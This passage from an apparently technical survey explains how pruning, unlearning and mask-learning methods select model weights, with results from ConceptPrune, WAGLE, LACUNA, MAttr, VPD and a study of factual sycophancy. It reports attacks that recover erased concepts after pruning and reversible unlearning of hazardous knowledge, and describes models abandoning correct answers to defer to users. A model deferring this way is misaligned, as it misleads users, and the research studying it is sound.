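The second condition gives the same result with a ratio or a difference, because the ratio is above 1 exactly when the difference is above 0. The weight's magnitude cancels here as well, so the condition tests whether input j is stronger on the concept prompts. Only the first condition distinguishes between weights that share an input.

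ConceptPrune therefore tends to prune large weights on strong inputs, provided the concept makes those inputs at least slightly stronger. A weight with an importance of 10 with the concept and 9.9 without it can pass both conditions. Set-difference selection would usually not prune such a weight. In the example, P and Q both pass the second condition, but P would be more likely to pass the first if they were in the same row.

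The method has two settings, k and the number of denoising steps to use. Chavhan and colleagues set k to 2% for most concepts and combined the weights selected in about the first 10 of 50 steps. Using too few steps missed part of the concept, while using more than 10 visibly lowered image quality. The selected weights made up less than 3% of the matrices considered, or about 0.12% of the whole model.

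In their main test on nudity, Chavhan and colleagues used 4,703 prompts designed to produce inappropriate images. The original model generated nudity for 796 of them and the pruned model for 47, a reduction of 94.1%. ESD, which fine-tunes the model to erase a concept, achieved a reduction of 88%. Pruning other parts of the model worked less well, reducing nudity by 67.8% for the first feed-forward matrix and by only 9.1% for the text encoder.

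They also erased ten kinds of object, one at a time. On average, an image classifier recognised the erased object in 1.7% of the images meant to show it, and the other objects in 85.9% of theirs. The best competing method in that comparison, UCE, scored 2.7% and 80.2%. Related concepts were harder to preserve, and erasing English springers, a breed of dog, also removed a few similar breeds.

To check the second condition, Chavhan and colleagues reversed it and pruned the weights that scored higher on the reference prompts. This distorted the objects and left Van Gogh's style in place. Their evidence is a few example images, without measurements.

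A concept can still be recoverable after pruning. Pruning reduced nudity by 94.1% on ordinary prompts, but when attackers with access to the pruned model searched for prompts that would bring it back, they succeeded 64.8% of the time. Attacks succeeded more often against UCE (93.2%) and less often against Selective Amnesia (11.3%), which needs much more training.

### Two levels in WAGLE

Most methods for making a language model forget something fine-tune it to reduce two losses together: a forget loss, which is low when the model no longer gives the unwanted responses, and a retain loss on everything else. *WAGLE* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2024) scores weights to choose which ones this fine-tuning may change. It freezes the others at their original values and does not set any weights to zero.

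Jia and colleagues argue that a weight's effect on forgetting should take into account that the model must also stay good at its other tasks. They express this as a bi-level problem, which is an optimisation problem with another one inside it. Give every weight a multiplier, and write c for the list of multipliers and c∘w for the weights after multiplication. The two levels are

upper: L_f(c∘w*(c)) − L_f(w*(1))

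lower: w*(c) = the weights w that minimise L_r(c∘w),

where L_f is the forget loss and L_r the retain loss. The lower level adjusts the model to do as well as possible on the retained data after a change in the multipliers. The upper level measures how much the forget loss has changed once that adjustment is complete. Hassibi and Stork also scored a weight after letting the rest of the network adjust, but they used the same loss for the score and the adjustment.

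Solving the lower level for each of 7 billion weights is out of the question, so Jia and colleagues approximate in three steps:

1. They use a first-order expansion for a small change in one multiplier. The forget loss then changes in proportion to its gradient gᵢ times the change in the product of multiplier and weight.
2. Part of that change in the product comes directly from the multiplier. The rest comes from the lower level's adjustment of the weight, which depends on the Hessian of the retain loss. They replace this Hessian with a single number γ for every weight and zero for every pair of weights. The adjustment becomes −rᵢ/γ, where rᵢ is the gradient of the retain loss.
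3. They drop a remaining term that is proportional to the square of the small change.

The result is

score(wᵢ) = wᵢgᵢ − rᵢgᵢ/γ.

WAGLE ranks weights by the absolute value of a score with two terms. The first is SNIP's weight-times-gradient product, computed on the forget loss, and the second is meant to account for retention. Both need only first derivatives, and computing the scores for a 7-billion-parameter model took about four minutes.

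The formula is a looser approximation than the derivation suggests. In the exact problem, the lower level can offset a halved multiplier by doubling the weight, which restores the original model and leaves the forget loss unchanged. The exact score for any small change is therefore zero. Only a multiplier of exactly 0, which prunes the weight, prevents this compensation. The closed formula gives nonzero values because its estimate of the adjustment leaves out this rescaling, so the score has to be justified mainly by how well it works.

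Which weights score highest depends on γ. Jia and colleagues set γ to 0.000001 for two of their tasks and to 10,000 or more for two others. For a weight of 0.02 with a retain gradient of 0.00001, the small γ makes rᵢ/γ equal to 10, so the second term is 500 times as large as the first. The score is then close to the product of the two gradients, and it is highest for weights that strongly affect both losses. With γ at 10,000 or more, the second term is negligible and the score is effectively SNIP's score on the forget data.

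Favouring weights that affect both losses would be a poor rule for pruning, because deleting them would damage the retained abilities. It makes more sense for choosing weights to fine-tune, because the training also includes the retain loss and can adjust the weights to suit both. WAGLE also worked best when it selected 80% to 95% of the weights for fine-tuning, so in practice it was choosing which 5% to 20% to freeze.

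Jia and colleagues tested it with three fine-tuning methods. GradDiff raises the ordinary loss on the forget data and lowers it on the retained data. NPO treats the original responses to the forget data as examples to avoid, and PO trains the model to reply with phrases such as "I don't know". The table gives results for TOFU, a benchmark in which a model must forget invented authors, and WMDP, which tests hazardous knowledge about biology and computer security. All scores run from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

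| Task and method | Forgetting, all weights | Forgetting, random selection | Forgetting, WAGLE | Utility, all weights | Utility, random selection | Utility, WAGLE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TOFU, GradDiff | 0.516 | 0.495 | 0.535 | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.813 |
| TOFU, NPO | 0.958 | 0.955 | 0.960 | 0.562 | 0.423 | 0.619 |
| TOFU, PO | 0.723 | 0.719 | 0.742 | 0.889 | 0.877 | 0.894 |
| WMDP, GradDiff | 0.656 | – | 0.687 | 0.446 | – | 0.553 |
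| WMDP, NPO | 0.687 | – | 0.703 | 0.375 | – | 0.503 |

In every row of the table, WAGLE did better than fine-tuning all the weights, but most of its gains on TOFU were small. The largest was in utility with NPO, where selecting weights at random did much worse than either WAGLE or fine-tuning all of them, so the choice of weights mattered there. The gains in utility on WMDP were larger, but there was no random selection for comparison, so we can't tell how much of them came from freezing the right weights and how much from freezing any weights at all.

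On TOFU, WAGLE selected a larger share of the weights in the MLP layers and in the attention matrices that carry content between tokens than in the matrices that decide which tokens to attend to. It also selected a larger share of the weights in early and middle layers than in late ones.

#### Planting information in known weights

None of these experiments can show whether a method found the weights that store the unwanted knowledge, because nobody knows which weights those are. Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) argue in *LACUNA* that checking a method against another attribution method would be circular, since it would show only that the two agree. They instead trained models so that they knew in advance which weights stored the knowledge.

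Researchers continued training OLMo language models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters on a mixture of ordinary text and personal details of 1,200 invented people. They divided the people into six groups and assigned each its own random 5% of the eligible weights. Text about a group could change only that group's weights, while ordinary text could change all of them. The information to forget came from three of the groups, and the information to keep came from the other three. A precise method should therefore change the weights assigned to the first three groups without changing those assigned to the other three.

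Boglioni and colleagues found that current unlearning methods looked successful when judged by the models' responses, but were highly imprecise about which weights they changed, and attacks could bring the information back. A simple gradient-based method, when given the location of the information, erased it well and resisted the same attacks.

This casts doubt on using a model's responses to infer that a method has found the right weights. Most of the evidence for ratio and contrast scores relies on the same inference. Pochinkov and Schoots expected pruning to be more likely than other methods to remove a behaviour rather than hide it, but they did not test whether retraining would restore it. However, LACUNA is unusual because its target weights are scattered at random, while ordinary training may store information in a more orderly way. A method that removes whole neurons could never match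 a random scatter of single weights, even if it works well on ordinary models.

### Pruning after removing a concept's subspace

A concept may not belong to any one weight or neuron. In *Concept-Aware Pruning via Disentangled Subspaces for Robust Convolutional Networks*, a 2026 workshop paper, Danek and Ramaswamy look for it in combinations of a layer's activations. Their method, Concept-aware Network Pruning, first switches off the concept inside an image classifier, then scores the filters (groups of weights that each detect a visual pattern) and removes those the altered classifier no longer needs.

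Let a be the list of activations in one layer. The method learns K groups of directions, U₁ to U_K, all at right angles to one another, and measures the activations along each group:

h_k = U_kᵀa

a = Σ U_k h_k.

The second line rebuilds the original activations exactly, so adding this step does not change the classifier's output. To remove concept k, the method sets U_k to zero, which deletes its term from the sum.

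Suppose a consists of two activations, (2, 1), and two concepts have the directions (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.8, 0.6). Then a has a component of 2 along the first direction and −1 along the second. Removing the second concept changes a to (1.2, 1.6). Both activations change and neither becomes zero, so deleting either filter would not have had the same effect.

The scores come from layer-wise relevance propagation, which divides the classifier's output among the units of the last layer and passes the shares back layer by layer, keeping the total the same. A concept's relevance is the sum of its directions' relevances, R(k) = Σ R(h) for all h in h_k, and the relevances of all the concepts add up to the output. Danek and Ramaswamy use these relevances to learn the directions and to help identify which group of directions represents an unwanted concept. A person can also identify it from heatmaps of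 the image regions that each group responds to.

Setting the concept's directions to zero stops relevance from passing through them. A filter that served only that concept then gets a relevance near zero, while one that also serves other concepts keeps the relevance it gets from those. The method removes the filters with the lowest relevance, 5% at a time, and fine-tunes the classifier for two epochs (passes through the data) after each round. It does not divide by or subtract a second score, because its objective is to preserve a classifier that already lacks the concept. A low score does not show that a filter served the concept, since a filter that was never useful for anything would also score low.

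Danek and Ramaswamy tested this on watermarks. Many photographs of cartons in ImageNet have watermarks, so a classifier can learn to treat a watermark as evidence of a carton. They trained VGG-16, an image network, to distinguish cartons from dugongs (large sea mammals). They then divided one layer's activations into four groups of 128 directions and removed the group that responded to watermarks. Over five runs, the pruned classifier was more accurate than one they pruned by relevance alone, both overall and on watermarked pictures of dugongs.

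The benefit disappeared on a harder task, telling crates from packets. Before pruning, the classifier correctly identified only about 60% of watermarked pictures of packets, which suggests that it relied heavily on watermarks. Concept-aware pruning did not significantly improve this accuracy. Danek and Ramaswamy suggest that the classifier relearned the watermark through other directions during fine-tuning. This is possible because their procedure switches off the concept only while computing the scores. Fine-tuning uses the layer's full activations and does not penalise the use of watermarks.

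## What changes when the selection is learned by optimising the objective?

Scores computed by removing one component at a time miss interactions between components, even if the scores are exact. Suppose two components do the same job, so that the loss is 0 if at least one of them is present and 1 if both are missing. Removing either one alone leaves the loss at 0, so both score 0, and a pruner that deletes the lowest-scoring components deletes both.

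Mask learning searches for the whole set at once. It gives every weight or component a mask value and adjusts these values by gradient descent, leaving the weights unchanged. Each adjustment depends on what the mask currently removes, so once the mask has removed one of two duplicates, the loss starts to depend on the other.

### A loss plus a price for size

The objective usually combines a loss on the task with a penalty on the number of components kept. Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery*, use it to look for circuits, which are small parts of a language model that are enough to produce a particular behaviour. They minimise

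(1 − λ)(L_faith + L_task) + λ Σ P(mᵢ ≠ 0),

where mᵢ is the mask value of component i. L_faith is the KL divergence between the full model's next-token probabilities and the circuit's, so it keeps the circuit's predictions close to the model's. L_task compares the logits of a right and a wrong answer. (Logits are the raw numbers that a model converts into probabilities.) It is zero once the right answer leads by a set margin. The last term is the expected number of components in the circuit.

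λ sets the penalty for keeping a component. If λ is 0.2, each additional component adds 0.2 to the total, so it is worth keeping only if it lowers the other two losses by more than 0.25. In the example with two duplicates, the total is 0.8 if the mask keeps neither, 0.4 if it keeps both and 0.2 if it keeps one. The best mask therefore keeps one. Either duplicate gives the same total, so the starting values and random noise determine which one is kept.

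Gradient descent needs small changes to have small effects, and a mask value that is either 0 or 1 cannot change by a small amount. Haider and colleagues therefore draw each mask value at random during training, from a distribution with one trainable number per component. The value fairly often falls slightly outside the range from 0 to 1, and they then clip it to exactly 0 or 1. The probability of a nonzero value changes smoothly with the trainable number, which makes the penalty differentiable. After training, they keep the components for which this probability exceeds one half.

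They also avoid setting removed components to zero. The model reads a normal prompt, such as "The war started in 1950 and ended in 19", and an altered one with 1901 in place of 1950. Each component then outputs

m × (its value on the normal prompt) + (1 − m) × (its value on the altered prompt).

Haider and colleagues argue that zeroing components puts a model into states it does not normally enter. An optimiser could then find a new way to do the task with the remaining parts, instead of finding the parts the intact model uses. This risk is greater for a learned mask than for a fixed formula, because the optimiser searches many combinations for one that lowers the loss.

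### Removing facts with a learned mask

Researchers can also use mask learning to look for weights to remove. In *Discovering Knowledge-Critical Subnetworks in Pretrained Language Models*, Bayazit, Foroutan and colleagues (2023) searched for small sets of weights whose removal stops a model from expressing particular facts. They used GPT-2 models with 117 million to 1.5 billion parameters. Each fact was a pair of words and a relation, such as (cafe, IsA, restaurant), and they turned it into a sentence for the model to complete. Each target set had between 11 and 40 facts.

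Unlike B-TAP, which scores removal and preservation separately, Bayazit and colleagues put both aims into a single loss. Their mask m is 1 for a weight to be removed, so the remaining model has the weights (1 − m)∘w. They minimise

λ₁L_suppress + λ₂L_facts + λ₃L_text + λ₄L_sparsity.

- L_suppress is the KL divergence from a uniform distribution over the whole vocabulary to the remaining model's prediction on a target fact. It is lowest when the model treats every possible next token as equally likely.
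- L_facts is the KL divergence from the original model's prediction to the remaining model's, on facts outside the target set.
- L_text is the same quantity on Wikipedia text.
- L_sparsity is the average of σ(lᵢ), where lᵢ is the trainable number behind weight i's mask and σ is the sigmoid function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. It discourages removing more weights than necessary.

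The forward pass uses a mask of exact 0s and 1s, made by adding noise to each lᵢ, applying a sigmoid and thresholding the result at 0.5. The backward pass skips the threshold, which would otherwise block the gradient.

The suppression term does not depend on which token is correct. Suppose the vocabulary has four tokens and the model gives the correct one a probability of 0.7 and the others 0.1 each, for a suppression loss of 0.43. If it gave 0.7 to a wrong token instead, the loss would still be 0.43, even though the model would no longer be expressing the fact. The objective therefore rewards low confidence in any answer, which is more than is needed to stop the model giving the right one. In practice the correct answer also moved down the ranking of all tokens, by an average of about 320 places in the smallest GPT-2 on facts from WordNet, a database of word meanings.

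The table shows how removing weights changed that model's perplexity, averaged over seven sets of WordNet facts and three random seeds. Bayazit and colleagues masked only weight matrices in the upper half of the model, so each share is a fraction of the weights in those matrices. The first row gives the perplexities before removal.

| Removed | Share | Target facts | Other facts | Wikipedia text |
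|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 162.4 | 73.2 | 37.7 |
| Learned set of weights | 1.4% | +590.9 | −0.2 | +0.5 |
| Random weights | 1.4% | +24.3 | +14.6 | +2.2 |
| Learned set of neurons | 4.7% | +715.9 | +22.2 | +4.1 |
| Random neurons | 4.7% | +23.8 | +8.3 | +8.3 |

The learned set of weights met all the aims much better than random weights did. Masking whole neurons suppressed the target facts a little more than masking single weights did, but it damaged other facts more than removing random neurons did. Bayazit and colleagues suggest that neurons that help represent the target facts also encode other relations, and that single weights are easier to separate. The results for weights also held for 20 other phrasings of the facts that were not used to train the mask.

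They then trained masks without each of the first three terms in turn. Without the suppression term, perplexity on the target facts fell by 7.2, because the mask only learned to do well on facts in general. Without the term for other facts, perplexity rose by about 21,000 on the target facts and 1,700 on the others, so the mask had disabled the model's ability to complete sentences of this kind. Without the term for ordinary text, perplexity on Wikipedia rose by 25.9 instead of 0.5. Learning a mask can therefore optimise the objective in unintended ways, including by damaging abilities that no term protects.

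#### Different seeds find different weights

When Bayazit and colleagues repeated the search for the same facts with another random seed, the two sets of weights had a Jaccard index of only 3% to 4%, compared with about 0.7% for random sets of the same size. Removing the weights that three seeds had in common raised perplexity on the target facts by 7.9, whereas removing each seed's set on its own raised it by 379 on average. Removing all the weights selected with any of the three seeds raised it by 1,984, but also raised perplexity on other facts by 45.

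Many different sets of about 1% of the weights therefore satisfy the objective, possibly because the model takes several steps to express a fact and interrupting any one of them is enough. The sparsity term then penalises masks that interrupt more than necessary. A weight that is missing from a learned mask may still help the model express the fact.

The removed knowledge was also partly recoverable. Bayazit and colleagues removed weights critical to facts behind 363 multiple-choice questions, then fine-tuned the model on other questions from the same benchmark. When they trained only a new output layer, accuracy on the 363 questions was close to the 20% expected from guessing, 14.4 points lower than without the removal. With two methods that adjust weights throughout the model, accuracy was only about 4 points lower than without the removal.

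### Learning an order instead of a set

A mask trained with one value of λ gives a set of one size, so comparing sizes requires training a new mask for each. λ also controls the size only indirectly. *Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya et al., 2026) replaces the penalty with a budget that changes at every training step. This training produces a single score for each component, and keeping the highest-scoring components gives a circuit of any chosen size.

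With N components, all scores s start at 0. Each training step of Matryoshka Attribution (MAttr) works as follows:

1. Pick a budget k at random from the whole numbers between 1 and N − 1, all equally likely.
2. Pick a base prompt and an altered prompt with a different correct answer.
3. Give each component the mask value mᵢ = σ(sᵢ + c). The number c is the same for all components, and is chosen to make the mask values add up to k.
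4. Run the model on the base prompt, mixing each component's output with its output on the altered prompt, in the proportions mᵢ and 1 − mᵢ.
5. Compute the loss on the base prompt's answer and use its gradient to update the scores.

Over many steps, this minimises the average loss across all budgets. The objective needs no size term, because step 3 fixes the size. The mask values can also be fractions, so the method doesn't have to approximate the gradient of a hard cutoff.

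The table gives the mask values for three components with scores of 2, 0 and −2.

| Score | Mask value, budget of 1 | Mask value, budget of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.96 |
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| −2 | 0.04 | 0.29 |

Every mask value rises with the budget, so each small circuit lies inside the larger ones. This nesting can rule out the best circuit at some sizes. If component C lowers the loss by 0.5, and A and B lower it by 1 together but do nothing alone, the best circuit of one component is C and the best of two is A and B, so nested circuits can't be the best at both sizes. The restriction seems to matter little in practice, since two older mask-learning methods, which are free to choose a different set at every size, produced sets that were on average 97% and 90% nested.

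Arora and colleagues also applied MAttr to the weight changes made by fine-tuning and found that a small share of those changes accounts for a chat model's refusals.

#### The link to gradient attribution

After one step of plain gradient descent, MAttr's scores are closely related to those of an older method, integrated gradients. Like a first-order score for setting a value to zero, integrated gradients multiplies the gradient by the difference between the base and altered values. However, it averages the result over a path from the altered prompt to the base prompt. Yvinec and colleagues used the same idea when they shrank neurons in small steps.

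The proof starts from the fact that all scores are 0 at first, so every component has the same mask value, t = k/N. Let e(t) be the derivative of the loss with respect to one component's mask value at that point, and ē(t) the average of these derivatives over all components. A sigmoid with the value t has the slope t(1 − t). Because the mask values must still add up to k, raising one score lowers all the other mask values slightly, which has the effect of subtracting the average. The gradient for the component's score is therefore

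t(1 − t)[e(t) − ē(t)].

Random budgets make t range evenly from 0 to 1. With a step size of η, the expected score after one step is then

−η ∫₀¹ t(1 − t)[e(t) − ē(t)] dt,

apart from an error that shrinks as the number of components grows. Integrated gradients uses the integral of e(t) alone. The first step of MAttr gives more weight to the middle of the path and measures each component against the average. From the second step on, the mask values differ, so each component's gradient depends on which others the model is currently keeping, and the two methods diverge.

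The learned selection depends on the optimiser. Adam, a common variant of gradient descent, divides each update by a measure of the gradient's recent size plus a small constant ε. If ε is tiny, the first update depends only on the gradient's sign. A component's score then reflects how often its effect is better than average across budgets, but not by how much. Arora and colleagues found that this hurt performance when they scored individual neurons, so they raised ε from its usual 0.00000001 to 0.01.

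### The measure of success is another objective

Arora and colleagues tested MAttr on the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which has 12 combinations of task and model. The models range from GPT-2 small to Llama-3.1-8B, and the tasks include arithmetic, multiple-choice questions and working out which of two people received something. On the official leaderboard, which uses a secret test set, MAttr scored 5.6 when it selected connections between components, compared with 1.95 for the runner-up.

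What these numbers mean depends on how the benchmark defines faithfulness. It takes the logit of the base prompt's correct answer minus the logit of the altered prompt's, and compares the circuit with the full model:

faithfulness = (circuit's difference − empty circuit's difference) / (full model's difference − empty circuit's difference).

Faithfulness is 0 for an empty circuit and 1 for the full model. The leaderboard's measure, CPR, is the area under the curve of faithfulness against circuit size, from 0.1% of the components to all of them.

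Faithfulness can be far above 1. If the logit difference is 2 in the full model, −2 in the empty circuit and 10 in some other circuit, that circuit's faithfulness is 3, because it favours the right answer much more strongly than the full model does. A circuit that matched the full model's logit difference at every size would have a CPR of about 1, so an average of 5.6 shows that MAttr found circuits that exaggerate the model's preference, probably by leaving out components that reduce the logit difference. The benchmark counts this as a success, although these circuits don't closely imitate the model.

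CPR also weights large circuits most heavily, because it measures circuit size on a linear scale. Half of the area comes from circuits with 50% to 100% of the components, and less than 1% from those with 0.1% to 1%. Even a random order scores about 0.25, only because faithfulness rises to 1 as the circuit grows to the whole model.

Arora and colleagues therefore introduced a second measure, Compactness. It replaces the logit difference with the share of examples on which the circuit prefers the right answer, and this share cannot exceed 1. It also measures size on a logarithmic scale, so circuits with 0.1% to 1% of the components account for a third of the total, and circuits with more than half of the components account for a tenth.

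The table gives both measures for circuits of single MLP neurons in a Llama model, averaged over four grammar tasks and four arithmetic tasks.

| Method | CPR | Compactness |
|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.25 | 0.02 |
| Gradient times difference | 1.5 | 0.48 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.5 | 0.60 |
| Mask learned with one fixed penalty | 4.8 | 0.25 |
| MAttr | 6.2 | 0.56 |
| MAttr, small budgets more often | 3.9 | 0.62 |

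The mask with a fixed penalty does much better than integrated gradients on CPR but much worse on Compactness. It was optimised for circuits of roughly one size, so its ranking is probably less informative for much smaller ones. MAttr does well on both, but integrated gradients is slightly better on Compactness unless MAttr samples small budgets more often. That change raises MAttr's Compactness from 0.56 to 0.62 and lowers its CPR from 6.2 to 3.9, so the distribution of budgets is part of the objective even though it does not appear in the loss.

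When the components are whole attention heads and MLP layers, learning again mainly increased the logit difference, which MAttr's training maximises, and hardly changed how small a circuit could be and still choose correctly. On the benchmark's validation data, MAttr had a CPR of 2.06, while a version without learning had 1.33, about the same as integrated gradients. Compactness was nearly equal with and without learning, at 0.48 and 0.47.

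Haider and colleagues report a similar disagreement between measures. They compared their method with Edge Pruning and DiscoGP, two earlier methods that learn masks, on a task where GPT-2 must choose between two names.

| Method | KL divergence from the full model (lower is closer) | Logit difference | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edge Pruning | 0.169 | 3.62 | 95.2% |
| DiscoGP | 6.687 | 8.75 | 93.1% |
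| Haider and colleagues | 0.466 | 5.01 | 95.8% |

Each method is best in one column. DiscoGP's circuit separates the two names most strongly, but its predictions over the whole vocabulary differ greatly from the model's. The comparison also leaves out circuit size. Haider and colleagues' circuit dropped half of the MLP layers and 76% of the attention heads, while Edge Pruning kept every MLP layer and dropped 43% of the heads.

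### Testing every permitted mask

All these methods select from parts the network already has, such as weights, neurons or heads. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that also learns the parts, called adVersarial Parameter Decomposition (VPD). VPD splits each weight matrix into a sum of simple matrices called subcomponents. Each subcomponent responds to one direction in the layer's input and writes to one direction in the layer's output.

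For example, the matrix with rows (3, 1) and (1, 3) is the sum of a matrix with rows (2, 2) and (2, 2) and a matrix with rows (1, −1) and (−1, 1). On the input (1, 1), the second matrix outputs zero, so only the first matters, while only the second matters on the input (1, −1). Both matrices contribute to all four weights, so a score for a whole weight would mix the two.

VPD therefore scores subcomponents, and gives each a separate score for every token. A second neural network, trained together with the subcomponents, predicts this score, called the causal importance g. It lies between 0 and 1. A value of 1 means that the model needs the subcomponent in full at that token, and 0 means that removing any part of it should leave the output unchanged. The objective is a weighted sum of five terms:

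- Two reconstruction terms measure the KL divergence between the original model's output and the output after partly removing subcomponents. One uses random masks and the other uses masks chosen to do as much damage as possible.
- A minimality term adds up the importance values (raised to a power), so that the model needs as few subcomponents as possible for each token.
- A frequency term adds a further penalty for subcomponents that are important on many tokens. It encourages the method to split a subcomponent that does two unrelated jobs.
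- The last term keeps the subcomponents' sum close to the original weight matrices.

#### Why the masks are adversarial

The reconstruction terms allow each subcomponent's mask value to be anything from g to 1. A subcomponent with g = 1 must stay, while one with g = 0 can be removed fully, partly or not at all, independently of the others. The output should stay the same under every permitted combination of mask values.

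VPD's requirement is much stricter than removing all the unimportant parts together and checking the output once. Suppose one part raises a logit by 5 and another lowers it by 5. Removing both changes nothing, so both would seem unimportant in a single check. Removing only the first lowers the logit by 5. VPD allows that mask if both importance values are 0, so the reconstruction loss pushes the values up until both parts count as important.

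It isn't possible to try every combination, and random ones can miss the problem. For example, suppose there are 100 independent pairs that cancel in this way, and each part has an effect of 0.1. If every mask value is a random number between 0 and 1, the errors from different pairs mostly offset one another, and the logit typically moves by about 0.4. The worst mask removes all the parts that raise the logit and keeps all those that lower it, which moves the logit by 10. VPD uses gradient ascent to look for masks like this, adjusting the mask values to increase the reconstruction loss while training adjusts the subcomponents and importance values to reduce it.

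#### How well the decomposition holds up

Bushnaq and colleagues applied VPD to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. They divided 24 weight matrices into 38,912 subcomponents, about 10,000 of which were ever used. On average, 205 were important at any one token.

The original model's loss on new text was 2.71. It rose to 2.84 when random masks partly removed the unimportant subcomponents, and to 2.99 when the importance values were used as the masks. The original model had reached a loss of 2.99 after 9.4% of its training compute, so the important subcomponents reproduce much of its behaviour but lose a good deal of what it learned later.

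Transcoders approximate a layer's computation with a larger set of simpler units. When each method used its usual training objective, VPD raised the loss less than transcoders did for the same number of active parts. VPD no longer had a consistent lead when the methods were trained and tested on a range of matching objectives, but its performance depended less than that of transcoders on whether the test objective matched the training objective.

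Adversarial masks did more damage the longer the search for them ran. The KL divergence from the original model was 0.83 after 20 steps of gradient ascent, 3.8 after 80 and 25 after 160. Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge that the decomposition is "clearly not at all robust" to the longer searches, although they doubt that complete robustness would be desirable. A learned importance of 0 therefore does not guarantee that a subcomponent is safe to remove in every combination with others, even though that is how the objective defines it.

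## How far do the selected weights change when the objective changes?

Two published methods usually differ in their data, formula and selection rule at once, so comparing the weights they select can't show how much of the difference comes from the objective. A few studies change one choice, keep the rest fixed and select the weights again.

Shapira and colleagues did this for factual sycophancy, in which a language model abandons a correct answer because the user favours a wrong one. They suspected that sycophancy is part of a broader and mostly useful behaviour, in-context updating, in which a model revises its answer based on information in the prompt. Tests on current models supported this. Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time, and the same suggestion from a trustworthy source 27% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 5, the figures were 78% and 98%. Opus 5, which resisted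 users better, also adopted far fewer suggestions from experts, textbooks and lookup tools, even though half of the suggestions were right.

### Changing only the target set

To find out whether the two behaviours rely on the same weights, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad selected 1,000 weights for each behaviour in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The sycophancy target set contained 512 multiple-choice questions that the model answered correctly on its own, but wrongly after the user suggested a wrong option or cast doubt on the right one. In the 512 examples of the other target set, the claims came from reliable sources and the user expressed no opinion. Both selections used the same rule and the same preservation set, which contained 256 plain factual questions and 256 examples from Alpaca.

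The table shows what share of the 1,000 sycophancy weights also appeared in other selections.

| Compared with | Qwen 7B | Llama 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy again, with new examples | 69.9% | 84.7% |
| Updating from reliable sources | 30.2% | 38.8% |
| Updating from reliable sources, false claims only | 28.2% | 37.5% |
| Answering TriviaQA questions | 0.7% | 1.0% |

About a third of the selected weights are shared between sycophancy and updating from reliable sources. Restricting the source claims to false ones slightly reduced this overlap. The restriction should have increased it if the shared weights simply helped the model give wrong answers, since every sycophancy example ends in one.

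### How to read an overlap

An overlap of a third is far more than chance would produce. Two random selections of k out of N weights share a fraction k/N of their selected weights on average. Here k is 1,000 and N is about 7 billion, so two random selections would almost never share even one weight.

Even a small overlap can far exceed chance. The sycophancy and TriviaQA selections for Llama share only 10 weights, but that is about 70,000 times as many as chance predicts. Some weights probably score high on almost any text, for example because their inputs are always strong. Overlap with a control task is a better baseline than chance because such weights contribute to it too.

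The rerun level is the upper reference point. A selection depends on which examples are in the data, so even two runs for the same behaviour disagree on 15% to 30% of the weights. The selection for reliable sources recovers a little under half as many of the sycophancy weights as a rerun for sycophancy does. The true gap between the behaviours may be somewhat wider, because the reruns used new preservation and target examples. The comparison between behaviours kept the preservation examples fixed, which should make its two selections more alike.

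Larger selections overlap more by chance. Two pruners that each remove half of a model's weights would share about half of their choices even if they chose at random, so a 60% overlap would be little evidence that their selections are related. A 60% overlap between two sets of 1,000 weights out of 7 billion would be strong evidence.

The amount of overlap also depends on how it is measured. If two sets of equal size share a fraction s of their weights, their Jaccard index is s/(2 − s). The 38.8% overlap for Llama therefore corresponds to a Jaccard index of 0.24, and the 84.7% for reruns corresponds to 0.73.

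Some of the shared weights may just help the model copy an option named in the prompt, and the TriviaQA control does not rule this out. TriviaQA questions are open-ended, while both other target sets consist of multiple-choice questions with a claim in the prompt, and the response is often the letter of the option that the claim names. The preservation set contains multiple-choice questions but no claims, so it would not protect weights that help with copying. Prompts that name an option for some other reason, such as an instruction to reply with B, would be a stricter control.

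### From shared weights to shared behaviour

Shapira and colleagues also zeroed the 1,000 sycophancy weights and measured both behaviours. On new questions, the share of answers that the user managed to change fell from 57.4% to 37.5% in Llama and from 51.3% to 29.4% in Qwen. Zeroing random weights of similar size from the same matrices changed these rates by at most half a percentage point. The effect extended to kinds of pressure not in the target set. When the user argued for the wrong answer, the rate fell from 89.7% to 55.4% in Llama and from 72.1% to 45.5% in Qwen.

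The next table shows how far a claim moved the model towards the answer it asserted, measured in log-odds, which is log(p/(1 − p)) for an answer with probability p. A movement of 6.14 multiplies the odds of an answer by about 460, and a movement of 2.86 by about 17.

| Claim in the prompt | Llama, before | Llama, after | Qwen, before | Qwen, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User asserts a wrong answer | 5.59 | 3.63 | 16.37 | 9.42 |
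| Reliable source asserts a wrong answer | 6.49 | 3.88 | 24.97 | 15.91 |
| User asserts the right answer | 5.91 | 2.95 | 19.06 | 13.29 |
| Reliable source asserts the right answer | 6.14 | 2.86 | 24.86 | 18.72 |

In Llama, pruning cut the influence of a wrong claim by 35% if it came from the user and by 40% if it came from a reliable source. In Qwen, the reductions were 42% and 36%. Pruning also reduced the influence of right answers, so the pruned models were less likely to accept a correction. Claims that cast doubt on an answer without naming another lost influence too, though much less in Llama than in Qwen.

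Removing the weights selected using examples of deference to users weakened the influence of reliable sources about as much as it weakened deference. The weights selected for the two behaviors overlap by a third, which would suggest a smaller effect. But weights that aren't selected for a behavior can still contribute to it, as with the refusals and explanations of harm that Orgad and colleagues studied.

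General damage to the models does not seem to explain the result, because scores on 12 other tests mostly changed by less than four points and both models could still learn the meaning of made-up labels from examples in the prompt. Pruning did not consistently reduce two other kinds of sycophancy, excessive praise for a user's work and excessive validation of a user's views, so the selected weights are specific to the behaviour in the target set rather than to sycophancy in general.

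Neither the target set nor the preservation set contained claims from reliable sources. This was deliberate, so that updating from sources would be a fair test of transfer, but it also meant that nothing in the objective protected useful updating. Adding examples of warranted corrections to the preservation set would show whether the remaining two-thirds of the weights are enough to reduce sycophancy.

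### Scoring the answer or the reasoning

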